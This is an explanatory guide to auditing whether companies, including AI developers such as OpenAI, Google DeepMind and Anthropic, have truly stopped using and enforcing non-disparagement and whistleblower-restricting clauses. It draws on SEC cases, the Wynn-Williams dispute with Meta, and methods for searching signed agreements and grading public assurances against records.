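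Outside law firms keep copies too. A lawyer drafting a settlement may well start from the last one the firm wrote for the same client, and that copy remains even after the client deletes the template from its own system.

A document can keep a clause in force without containing it, by adopting the terms of another contract. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. D. E. Shaw told departing staff in exit letters that nearly all of their employment agreement would "remain in full force and effect". For some investment staff, it also copied the ban on disclosing confidential information into the letters. Correcting the original agreement does not correct these copies. D. E. Shaw corrected its employment agreement in 2019 but went on reminding some leavers of the uncorrected ban until June 2023.

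OpenAI's General Release similarly kept in force the confidentiality agreement that staff had signed on joining, and attached a copy. Removing the non-disparagement clause from the release would not have changed the attached agreement. An employment contract that requires staff to follow the handbook can also keep a handbook clause in force.

Share agreements are easy to overlook because the human resources department may not hold them. For example, section 7.5 of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required people leaving OpenAI to sign a release to keep their units. That section required them only to give up legal claims, and the ban on criticism came from the form OpenAI gave them. An auditor has to read both documents together to see how the threat worked.

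### Foot Locker's missed forms

A company can miss some forms even when it starts removing a clause on its own initiative. Foot Locker began removing its award waiver before the SEC contacted it about the issue, but removing it from every form took from March to June 2024.

The SEC did not report how many people signed in those last months. About 148 people signed over four years, an average of three a month, so the number may be around ten. It could be much higher if there was a round of layoffs in that period. Those who signed included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who were well placed to notice a securities violation.

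Law firms disagree about what prompted Foot Locker's final corrections. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) says the SEC contacted the company in June 2024 and that some forms stayed unchanged until then. Troutman (2026) says Foot Locker finished the corrections before the SEC made contact. The order confirms only that the work began before the contact, and it doesn't give the contact's date. It also credits Foot Locker with prompt steps afterwards, which fits Debevoise's account slightly better. An auditor would want to know which account is right, because a company has a working check if it found the missed forms itself, but may not if it needed a regulator to prompt it.

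In May 2026 Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000, which Debevoise calculates as $1,000 per agreement. The SEC did not require it to write to the people who had signed or to certify that it had fixed its forms. By then Dick's Sporting Goods had bought the company, and with it the forms and the old agreements.

### Why a general correction does not cure a later document

D. E. Shaw tried to correct all its agreements with one message. On 15 March 2017 it told staff by email that nothing in any agreement with the firm prevented them from contacting regulators, and that they did not have to tell the firm if they did. It put similar wording in its ethics code and handbook, and had staff acknowledge the code every year. This was a serious effort, and many employees probably understood their rights while they worked there.

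D. E. Shaw did not change its template employment agreement until April 2019. It did not correct its release for departing employees until June 2023, during the SEC's investigation. Since 2011, about 400 departing employees had declared in that release that they had filed no complaint against the firm with any authority. Some of them had millions of dollars in deferred pay at stake. The firm paid a $10 million penalty.

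The email could not fix the release because it dealt with a different problem. Suppose an analyst relied on the email to report the firm to a regulator in 2018, then left in 2020. The email had allowed her to report in secret, but to collect her deferred pay she had to sign a release stating that she had never complained.

A later contract may also override an earlier assurance. In OpenAI's General Release, for example, the employee agreed that the document replaced earlier understandings on the same subject and that she had not relied on any statement outside it. Someone who signed it after receiving a reassuring email would have trouble using that email in a dispute. A judge might still enforce the assurance, but few people would risk their savings on that possibility.

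Even without such terms, a departing employee will probably give more weight to the contract in front of her than to an email from three years earlier. An exit letter that repeats the old ban is also the kind of reminder that changed the freelance recruiters' behaviour in the noncompete experiment.

The SEC knew of one former D. E. Shaw employee who was initially discouraged from talking to its staff by the confidentiality terms in the employment agreement and release. It did not report when this person left or whether they had seen the email. Goodwin's *Employers Are Strongly Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection Language in Agreements* (2023), a law firm's alert, says the SEC did not find that anyone was actually impeded. That seems to conflict with the order, although the order's phrase "initially discouraged" suggests that the person eventually spoke to SEC staff.

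D. E. Shaw tried to contact only some of its former staff when it finally corrected the release. From September 2023 it made reasonable efforts to reach two groups: people who had joined after the 2017 email and left without signing the corrected employment agreement, and people who had signed a release on or after the day of the email. Someone who signed a release and left in 2014 therefore did not get the email and, as far as the order shows, was not contacted later. If the firm used the release at a steady rate, about 190 of the 400 people who signed it did so before the email.

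### Searching the agreements signed since the change

The best way to check whether a company has stopped using a clause is to read the agreements people have signed since the company said it stopped. A blank template is weaker evidence, because staff may be using an old copy saved somewhere else.

The auditor starts by listing every form, including those held by overseas offices, outside law firms, employment agencies and the administrator of the share plan. Debevoise's checklist adds retention agreements, training materials and the documents for share sales. The list should also include consulting agreements, which featured in the SEC's September 2024 settlements with seven companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* (2024). The company will probably forget some forms, so the auditor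 should also take the agreements signed in the year before the change and group them by wording. A group that matches no form on the list suggests that the company left one out.

The auditor and the company fix a change-over date, after which nobody should sign the old wording. They should agree on the date before searching for agreements that contain that wording, or the company will be tempted to move it past the last one found. The date should apply to when employees sign, because an employee may receive a form in May and sign it in June. A careful company replaces any unsigned offers that still contain the old wording.

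Next, the auditor searches every agreement signed after that date. Fragments such as "disparag" work better than whole sentences, since they also catch "disparaging" and "disparagement". Scanned pages may contain no searchable text, so someone has to convert them to text or read them. Before trusting the search, the auditor should run it on 20 old agreements that contain the clause. If the search finds only 17, it needs better terms.

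A search for the original wording can miss a reworded clause. To find one, the auditor can use software to compare each signed agreement with the approved new form, then read every difference. This check would have caught the $75,000 charge at Brink's, which the search would have missed. The auditor should also look for phrases that bring in other documents, such as "remain in full force", and read those documents.

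Sampling can miss leftover clauses, because there may be few of them and they often come from a single office or lawyer. If 6 of 600 agreements contain the old clause, a random sample of 60 would miss all six more than half the time.

Each hit then has to be traced to the file that produced it. The email that delivered the agreement usually shows who prepared it, and that person can say where the text came from. Suppose an AI developer announces that it stopped using a lifetime non-disparagement clause on 1 June. Six months later, an auditor searches all 260 agreements and exit letters issued or signed since then and gets 23 hits:

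| Document | Hits | Source | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements sent in May and signed in June | 5 | The old form, since withdrawn | Replace unsigned offers at the next change |
| Layoff agreements from the London office | 3 | A copy on the office's shared drive | Delete the copy and link to the new form |
| A settlement with a former manager | 1 | An outside law firm's 2023 draft | Have the firm replace it and confirm this in writing |
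| Exit letters that keep the joining contract "in full force" | 14 | The standard exit letter | Rewrite the sentence |

Only nine of these documents contain the clause. The 14 letters do not, but they refer back to joining contracts that do. If the company had already released those 14 people from the clause, the letters could make them think it was back in force.

Withdrawing the old template matters more than correcting an individual agreement, because the London office would otherwise use its copy again at the next layoff. The company should keep one locked copy of each old form as evidence. It must also send a release letter to the nine people who signed after 1 June, who would be missing from a mailing list closed on that date, and to any of the 14 it has not yet released.

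The auditor repeats the search after some months, because old wording can return. At Brink's, a few confidentiality agreements signed between May and July 2018 let staff disclose trade secrets to government agencies to report suspected crimes. Later agreements left this wording out. The SEC did not explain why, but staff may have been working from more than one copy of the form. Six months is a reasonable interval for forms in regular use. A form for mass layoffs may sit unused for two years, so the auditor should inspect the blank form now and search again after the next layoff.

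### What a clean result shows

If the search finds nothing, the company did not use the old wording in the agreements it handed over for that period. This is stronger evidence that the old templates are out of use if there were many agreements and the company handed over all of them, which the auditor can check against payroll and the e-signature archive. For example, eight clean exit agreements from one office are weak evidence about a company with forms in five countries.

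Finding no old terms in new contracts doesn't show whether people who signed earlier are still bound by them. International Business Times UK reported that Google was changing the terms only for new hires, so a search of new Google DeepMind contracts could find no restriction on former staff while existing employees remain bound. Foot Locker's agreements from July 2024 onwards should also pass such a search, but people who signed its award waiver earlier would still have it in their contracts unless the company has since released them.

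## How to show that an old clause is not being enforced

Corrected templates protect only people who have yet to sign. People who signed the old forms depend on the company's promise not to enforce the clause, unless the company releases them. An auditor cannot observe non-enforcement directly, so she can only search the places where enforcement would have left a record and report whether she found any.

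Finding no record of enforcement is also ambiguous. Suppose 400 people signed a lifetime non-disparagement clause and the company has never acted against any of them. The company may have decided to leave critics alone, or the clause may have deterred people so well that there were no critics. It could truthfully say "We have never enforced this" in both cases. The auditor therefore needs to know how many signatories said something the company might have wanted to punish.

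### The forms enforcement takes

Enforcement includes anything a company does to a signatory because of what they said or might say. Lawsuits are the easiest form to find but probably among the rarest, because a letter is cheaper and often has the same effect.

| Form | Record it leaves | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Court file | Anyone, unless the court seals it |
| Arbitration claim | The claim, the arbitrator's orders, fee invoices | The two sides, and outsiders if one side publishes |
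| Warning letter | Copies held by the sender and the recipient | The company, its law firm, the recipient |
| Lawyer's telephone call | Phone log, diary entry, line in a law firm's bill | The company, its law firm, the recipient if she remembers it |
| Withheld severance or deferred pay | Payroll entry, instruction to stop the payment | The company, the person not paid |
| Blocked share sale | List of eligible sellers, committee minutes | The company, the share plan's administrator |
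| Approach to a publisher, event organiser or new employer | Letter or email | The company, whoever received it |

Outsiders can search court files, and they can sometimes learn of arbitrations because California requires arbitration providers to publish basic data on many employment cases. Detecting other forms of enforcement requires access to the company's records or help from the people affected, who may not know themselves that the clause was used against them. For example, a former employee whom the company excluded from a share sale may notice only that she wasn't invited.

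Telephone calls are the easiest form of enforcement to miss. Suppose a lawyer calls a former engineer the day before her article comes out and politely mentions that the company takes her agreement seriously, and she withdraws the article. The only record may be a line in the law firm's monthly bill, such as "Call with former employee re publication, 0.3 hours." An auditor who asks only for claims and letters will not see that bill.

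### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 after three and a half years as a research engineer. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over the company's current military contracts, rather than speculative fears about AI. Her contract barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. According to Radar Digital, she told the BBC that she had decided to disregard it. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google's complicity* (2026) reports that she worried about the legal consequences but thought speaking was worth the risk, and that she urged others to do the same.

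*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that she also shared the contract itself. Liguori had looked into other leading AI developers and found none with a clause as restrictive. Steinhorn does not say how Liguori checked. OpenAI's old exit agreement also had no end date, but OpenAI has since released many of the people who signed it.

Colleagues in Britain then read their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some openly criticised it and others posted emoji that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*. The *Washington Post* reported the dispute on 3 November. According to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), the newspaper had seen a contract with no expiry date on the ban and had interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of consequences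 from the company.

A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google had recently removed the section that extended the ban past the end of employment from its contracts for new hires. If that is the only change, new hires are still barred from criticising Google publicly while they work there. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying that the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

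Staff wanted Google to make the same change to contracts they had already signed. Nobody has published the number of people affected. Steinhorn puts the London office at 1,200 employees, but that excludes former employees and may include recent hires on the new terms.

Most recently, Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the company is "looking to retroactively amend" the signed contracts. She gives no source, wording or date for the amendment, and none of the other reports discussed here confirms it. London staff will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for them. A union could press for the amendment, although according to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. An amendment offered only to current staff would not help Liguori or anyone else who has already left.

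### What the executive promised

The reports differ on what the executive said. Radar Digital writes that Google "does not apply" the restriction to former employees, Ette Media that the clause "would not be enforced" against staff who had left, and The A.V. Club that Google "doesn't plan to enforce" it. These describe a current practice, something close to a promise, and an intention. All three outlets were retelling the *Post*'s article, so the differences may come from their rewriting, but they still matter because a statement of intention is much weaker than a promise, and neither releases anyone from the clause. An auditor should get the executive's original message and find out who received it. By all accounts the executive was addressing current employees, so the former staff whom the statement protects would have had to learn about it from a newspaper or a friend.

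There is a reasonable case for accepting a statement like this for a while. It can cover everyone at once, including people the company cannot find, while amending contracts one by one takes time. Google made its statement during a public row, so suing a former researcher now would embarrass the company. English courts can also hold a company to a clear promise that someone has relied on, although the company can often withdraw it by giving reasonable notice.

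Liguori's own case is some evidence that Google does not intend to enforce the clause. She broke it openly and repeatedly, and none of the reports discussed here mentions any action against her. But she is only one person, and Google would be particularly unwise to sue someone so well known. English law generally allows six years to bring a claim for breach of contract, so Google could still sue in 2032 over her October interviews.

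The best argument against relying on the statement is that if Google will never use the clause, it would lose very little by deleting it. Defamation law already deals with damaging falsehoods by former employees, which a company might give as a reason to keep the clause, and confidentiality terms protect Google's secrets. Spider's Web points out that staff who criticise their employer are not automatically impartial and may misjudge a risk or lack context, but Google can answer a mistaken critic in public. The clause mainly adds a ban on criticism that is true or a matter of opinion.

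### What UK law already voids

Part of the clause has no legal force, regardless of what Google decides. Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a "protected disclosure". This protection continues after the worker leaves.

A protected disclosure must convey information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show a kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must also reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. The conditions are stricter for going to a newspaper than for going to a regulator. The worker must usually have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have a good reason for not doing so, and going public must be reasonable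 in the circumstances.

A DeepMind engineer who told the right regulator that a product was endangering patients would probably have this protection. She probably would not have it if she wrote an article arguing that Google should not sell AI to armies, because that is an opinion about a business that may be lawful. Many warnings about AI fall between these two cases. A researcher who believes that a model could become dangerous in two years may struggle to show that her information fits the Act, and she has to decide whether to speak without knowing how a tribunal would rule.

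The statute protects some of the most serious reports, but former staff have only Google's statement to protect them when they make other reports. Relying on the statement is acceptable for a few months while Google prepares amendments, but it is a poor permanent arrangement.

### Meta's claim against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A company may act on a clause many years after an employee signs it. Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her severance agreement barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its executives and sent disputes to arbitration, according to her later lawsuit, the *SWW Complaint* (2026). Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that, according to Meta, she accepted $780,000 in return.

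Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025, about seven and a half years after she left. The Next Web's *Sarah Wynn-Williams sues Meta over efforts to keep her quiet* (2026) says that Meta filed its arbitration claim on publication day. The next day, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, according to TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment*. The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim under the contract and would suffer immediate, irreparable loss without an order. The ruling is provisional and stays in place unless the full arbitration reverses it.

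Meta told the broadcaster KQED that it took legal action because the allegations were "false and defamatory". It said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation at the time had found her allegations misleading and unfounded. In her complaint, she alleges that Meta fired her before she could give human resources all her evidence about the conduct of Joel Kaplan, a senior executive.

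The arbitrator's order does not settle whether the book's claims are true. The publisher, Macmillan, said that the order does not mention them, according to Fortune (2025). Under a non-disparagement clause, Meta did not need to prove them false. Meta had also named Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books in the arbitration request, though neither had signed the severance agreement. Macmillan replied that the order had no effect on it and kept promoting the book.

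Meta was still pursuing the matter more than a year later. She says in her lawsuit that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach, according to Fortune (2026). According to PPC Land's account of her complaint, she appeared at the Hay Festival, a literary event where the organisers had agreed not to sell her book, and sat through the panel in silence. On 12 June 2026 Meta asked the arbitrator to impose immediate sanctions, arguing that her presence beside other critics of the company was itself a violation. Most of these steps took place in private proceedings, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from her lawsuit.

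She filed that suit in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. According to Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), a statement from her lawyers, she asks the court to halt the arbitration and cancel the interim award. She argues that she signed the severance agreement under duress. At a later hearing, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money. None of these reports mentions a ruling. On 4 December, Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, described her as still under the order. He wrote that she had signed the clause when she joined, but her complaint and TheWrap place it in the severance agreement.

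An auditor who looked at her file in 2024 might have found no enforcement, because she had not yet published her book. That finding would not have predicted what happened in 2025. The case also weakens the argument that bad publicity will protect Google's critics. The Next Web notes that *Careless People* reached number one after the arbitrator's order, and Meta still kept enforcing the clause. But none of the reports suggests that Meta had ever promised not to enforce it, as Google now appears to have done.

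### Action on a different ground

A company can truthfully say that it has never enforced a non-disparagement clause even if it has used other grounds to act against someone who spoke out. That person still has to keep the company's secrets and return its documents, and the company can still sue them for defamation. It may also have discretion over their bonus or share sale and not have to give a reason for its decision.

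Sometimes the other ground is genuine. If a former engineer publishes an article revealing the design of an unreleased model, the company has good reason to act, even if the article also criticises the company's safety work.

Three recent dismissals at OpenAI show how hard it can be to tell from outside whether a company has punished staff for speaking out. Huo (2026) reports for NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, that the three workers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. They were current employees, so the dispute does not show whether OpenAI has kept its 2024 promise about old exit agreements, but an auditor checking that promise could meet the same kind of disagreement.

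Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee may have broken a real rule and still received a harsher penalty because she was a critic.

An auditor with access to the files can test this by checking whether the investigation began before or after the criticism, who asked for it, and whether the rule was in the written policy at the time. The most useful evidence is usually how the company treated other people who did the same thing.

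Suppose that 12 employees at an AI developer improperly shared internal documents over two years. Four of them had criticised its safety work. The company dismissed three of those four and only one of the other eight. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. There are 495 ways to choose which four of the 12 lose their jobs, and 33 of them include at least three of the critics, so a random choice would produce a result at least this lopsided about 7% of the time. The critics may also have shared more sensitive documents. The auditor should read all 12 files before deciding whether the company treated similar cases differently.

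### The search an auditor should run

A company may pursue a critic over confidentiality instead of disparagement. An auditor should therefore start by identifying the company's critics, because searching legal files for the word "disparagement" will miss such cases.

The reviewer first lists the signatories who have criticised the company publicly, in articles, interviews, books, testimony or social media posts. She then searches for each name in the legal department's files, outside law firms' bills, records of stopped payments and share sales, and letters to publishers or new employers. If she finds that the company acted against any of them, on any ground, she reads the file to see why.

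That list omits people the company stopped before they published. To find them, the auditor can add a question to the confirmation requests she sends to former staff: "Has anyone acting for the company contacted you about something you said or planned to say?" The engineer who withdrew her article after a phone call would answer yes. The company's written permission for former staff to talk to the auditor should cover this question too.

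Companies may withhold some legal files because the law protects confidential advice from their lawyers. A warning letter the company has already sent to a former employee is not confidential advice, so the auditor can insist on seeing it. To check for telephone calls, she can ask for law firms' bills with everything blacked out except the date, the hours and the name of the person called. If the company refuses even that, her report should say so.

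She should test this search, like the one for old templates, on known cases, such as warning letters that former employees have shown her. If it misses any of them, its failure to find others is little evidence that no others exist.

Finding that no critic faced action is stronger evidence when more people have spoken out. If 14 critics faced no action, the auditor can use the formula for confirmation samples to rule out that the company acts against more than about 19% of critics like them. For one critic, such as Liguori, that limit is 95%, so her case alone is almost no guide to how Google would treat others. The true uncertainty is greater, because people who expect trouble are more likely to stay silent.

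Suppose that 14 of an AI developer's 400 signatories have criticised it since it promised not to enforce the clause, and the auditor finds no action against any of them. She could write: "We found no record that the company acted, on any ground, against the 14 signatories we identified as public critics between June 2024 and November 2026. Eleven of them told us the same." If the company had refused to show her its law firms' bills, she would add that her search might have missed telephone calls.

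She could not write that the company does not enforce the clause, because the other 386 signatories have not tested it. She also could not write that the company will never enforce it.

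## Comparing public assurances with the records

A company may tell the press that it never enforces its old clauses, but an auditor cannot write this merely because she found no cases of enforcement. A former employee who missed the letter releasing her from those clauses may have little besides the company's public statements to rely on when she decides whether to speak. The auditor should therefore compare each public statement with the company's documents.

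### Taking a statement apart

Most corporate statements contain several claims, and some may be true while others are false, so the auditor writes each on a separate line. On 22 May 2024, for example, OpenAI made five claims to Vox. It said that it had never taken away vested equity, that it never would, that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, that it was releasing former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual, and that it would tell those employees so.

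She then identifies the date, people and documents that each claim covers. "Former employees" could mean everyone who ever left OpenAI or only those who signed the standard agreement. She also gets the company's own words where she can, because reporters paraphrase. According to CNBC's report of the May memo, reproduced in *OpenAI Fallout*, OpenAI promised not to enforce other non-disparagement terms, but the email that Beth Barnes received contained only the weaker phrase "does not intend to enforce". Reports of Google's assurance about former DeepMind staff differ in the same way.

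Before opening any files, she writes down which record would confirm or contradict each claim. If she waits until she has seen the files, she may settle for whatever the company supplied.

Finally, she grades the claim. It is supported if the record that should confirm it does so, and contradicted if any record is inconsistent with it. It is too vague to test if no record could show it to be false. It is untested if a record would settle the question but nobody outside the company has examined that record. "Untested" is not a criticism, since an outsider would give most true statements about employment contracts that grade. A promise about the future also starts as untested, and a single breach contradicts it.

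### Whether OpenAI took back vested equity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox first reported on the exit agreements. He wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity".

The register of units would confirm Altman's claim. Under section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's 2023 agreement for Aestas, LLC, a departing member's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero" unless she signs a release within 60 days. This requires no decision by the company, so if someone with vested units refused to sign, either she lost them or OpenAI chose not to apply its own agreement. Altman's claim implies that OpenAI chose not to apply it every time.

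An auditor could check this quickly by listing the people who left with vested units and never signed a release, then comparing their holdings on the day they left with their holdings now. The list is probably short, because Vox reported that most people signed. The auditor should also look for cancellations under section 7.5(d), which lets the company cancel the units of a former member it has removed on certain grounds, including a good-faith finding that their continued membership would seriously harm the company.

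Nobody has published such a check, so the claim is untested. It may well be true, since Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents and reported several threats but no case in which OpenAI carried one out.

Even if the company has clawed nothing back, as it claims, the Aestas agreement gives it two other powers it could use against a critic. It can buy out a former member or exclude her from a tender offer, an organised sale that may be her only chance to turn units into money. Using either power would not make the claim false.

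### "Never used" and "never threatened"

The documents show that OpenAI threatened departing employees' equity. Its exit letter told people with vested units that they had to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". When one departing employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied by email that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Altman's post did not deny that OpenAI had made such threats, though a hurried reader could take it that way.

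The employee who refused his first exit papers received a second set, which warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". When Vox asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That statement covers people who join a competitor, but not people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company. The spokesperson added that OpenAI did not expect this to change, which does not commit the company to keeping the practice.

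The difference matters because, as with the clause itself, a company never has to carry out a threat that works.

The representative who mentioned the equity also wrote that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". An auditor can assess that claim too. OpenAI's own rules did not require the seven-day deadline, since the Aestas agreement allowed 60 days. It is less clear whether they required the ban on criticism, because Section 7.5(c) calls only for a release of claims but lets the company insist on a form "acceptable to the Company". If "the book" meant ordinary industry practice, the claim looks weak. Chambord Benton-Hayes, one of four employment and labour law experts Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

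Altman's summary, "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", is too vague to test. It could mean that nobody loses units, or that everyone may sell on equal terms.

### Whether OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman also wrote of the cancellation provision that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published company documents signed by executives.

Altman signed the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, as chief executive of the company that managed Aestas. His name appears three times on the signature page because he also signed on behalf of the members. So he approved a document containing section 7.5(c) and could have read it.

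His signature does not prove he read the provision, which comes about fifty pages into a dense legal agreement. Chief executives often sign such documents on a lawyer's summary. His words are also ambiguous, because "this was happening" could refer to the existence of the provision or to the way staff were using it on people who left. The signature is serious evidence that he knew the provision existed, but it does little to show whether he knew how staff were using it. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

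The case against Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is stronger. In a message to employees that Vox obtained, he acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said "the team did catch this ~month ago". But Kwon's signature, as general counsel, is on the exit letter, which is less than two pages long and states the threat in one plain sentence. Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, also signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the General Release. It is hard to believe that none of the three knew what departing employees were signing. The most innocent explanation is that the signatures were added automatically to routine paperwork, which the company could show if it were true.

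To find out what each person knew, an auditor would look for drafts with comments, emails summarising the terms, and departing employees' questions that staff had passed up to management. Some of these will be confidential legal advice. The dates of the emails to departing staff would also help. Vox dates at least one of them to spring 2024. If any were sent after the team had "caught" the problem, the company kept making the threat after it knew about the problem.

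Altman wrote in his post that the provision was in "our previous exit docs", which suggests that OpenAI had already replaced them. But on 22 May the company apologised that "we're only changing this language now", so "previous" was probably premature. The exit papers did contain the provision, but the Aestas agreement did too, so his description was incomplete.

### What OpenAI told Congress

The records support OpenAI's claim in May that it was releasing former staff, but only for some of those who signed, because some emails only stated an intention and some early signatories received no email.

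OpenAI made a broader claim in Kwon's 31 July reply to a letter that five senators had sent Altman on 22 July. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described the reply in a letter of 8 August (U.S. Senate, 2024). By their account, OpenAI said it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and told them so in May, then sent a follow-up message and updated the relevant documents in July.

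NDTV reported the same reply as a pledge not to enforce the agreements, with an exception. That differs from voiding a clause for all, which would leave OpenAI nothing to enforce and no room for an exception. "All" may be the lawmakers' word and not Kwon's, but taken literally, it conflicts with the exception. For people whose May email stated only an intention, whether OpenAI voided the clause depends on what the July message said.

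Warren and Trahan were right to ask for copies of the May and July messages and of the updated documents. They also asked for every version of the employee handbook since January 2022, because Kwon had written that the handbook now allows reports to any government agency. And they asked which document prevails if the handbook and an employment agreement conflict, which was a good question because a permissive handbook is little use to someone whose exit agreement overrides it.

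Senator Grassley (2024) had also asked for copies of any updated agreements, after his staff had twice requested records from OpenAI in July. He wanted to know how many employees since 2023 had asked the company for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and he asked for the records of each request. An employee who asks permission probably believes she needs it, so even a few requests would show that the agreements were affecting people's behaviour, whatever OpenAI had intended.

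These requests would have produced evidence. The five senators' letter (Office of Senator Brian Schatz) had asked OpenAI for commitments on employment agreements. OpenAI could make these commitments without letting anyone check its earlier ones.

In their August letters, Grassley asked OpenAI to reply by 15 August, and Warren and Trahan asked for a reply by 22 August. None of the sources discussed here reports a reply to either letter. The claims about the July message and the handbook therefore remain publicly untested.

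### Grading the critics too

An auditor should also check the accusers' claims against the records, partly because it is fair and partly because the company will seize on any exaggeration.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers, KKC, called the contracts illegal in a press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). Warren and Trahan's letter quotes four specific allegations, which an auditor can compare with the 2024 General Release.

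| Allegation about OpenAI's agreements | The 2024 General Release |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clauses did not exempt reports to the SEC | Probably wrong for this form. Under paragraph 5, "nothing herein" prevents the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency. |
| Staff needed consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | Doubtful for this form. Paragraph 12 requires written consent for disclosures, but paragraph 5 probably overrides it. The confidentiality agreement that staff signed on joining is separate and might have no such exception. |
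| Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret | Right. Paragraph 10 does this, with exceptions for disclosures that the law requires or protects. |
| Staff had to give up whistleblower awards | Arguable. Paragraph 5 gives up money from claims that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf, which may not include an award. |

OpenAI used several forms over the years, so an allegation that doesn't match this form could be true of another. The complaint also concerned employment agreements in general, not only exit papers.

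Other accounts contain small overstatements. Warren and Trahan wrote that departing employees "would lose all vested equity" if they criticised OpenAI, but paragraph 11 allowed the company to recover equity only if it established a breach. The first Vox article, which the software developer Willison quotes, more accurately reported that they "can lose" it. It also reported that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Paragraph 10 protects the "terms" and does not mention the agreement's existence, but anyone who explains that she may not criticise OpenAI has revealed a term, so Vox was close to right.

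Vox's second article reported that the company could cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Section 7.5(d) of the published Aestas agreement is narrower and applies only to members removed on particular grounds. Those grounds are so broad that the restriction would give a dismissed critic little protection.

### Anthropic's statement and its later policy

Anthropic had not publicly described its use of non-disparagement terms until early July 2024, when one of its founders explained the company's position on a public forum. Jack Clark, another founder, confirmed that the statement was official.

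The founder said that Anthropic had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It is reasonable to accept this, because the admission is against the company's interest and at least one former employee confirmed having signed such an agreement. He also said that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. If so, its former staff were in a much better position than OpenAI's, because those who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept the shares they had already earned. That claim could be checked against the severance agreements and equity plan, but nobody outside the company has reported doing so, and nobody has produced a document that contradicts it.

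In the same statement, the founder said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. Within days, a former employee replied that their agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden them to reveal that it existed. Anthropic then said it was not claiming that it had never offered confidential agreements of this kind.

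Both accounts could be literally true, since some agreements may have been unclear while others were explicit. But most people would have taken the original statement to mean that no agreement had plainly required secrecy. When the literal meaning and the natural reading differ, an auditor should grade both. Here the literal claim is untested, and the former employee's account contradicts the natural reading, which the company's own clarification also undermines.

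Anthropic said that it would not enforce the old terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns, and invited anyone worried about an agreement to email human resources. It did not announce a general release. The former employee who had objected later reported being fully released from the terms, but others had only the statement about safety concerns. They could not rely on it if they wanted to criticise Anthropic on other subjects, such as its treatment of staff.

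The company also said it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. An auditor could test this by searching agreements signed after that date for the terms, though 1 June is only when the removal began.

Anthropic has since made a standing commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how it manages the risks of its models. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises that it "will not impose" non-disparagement terms on current staff, former staff or job applicants if those terms could "impede or discourage" them from voicing safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it offers must leave people free to raise such concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

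This is better than the 2024 statement. It forbids wording that merely discourages people from speaking out, so Anthropic could not defend a clause by pointing out that a court would never enforce it. It covers public statements as well as reports to a regulator, and it deals with the secrecy that caused the 2024 dispute.

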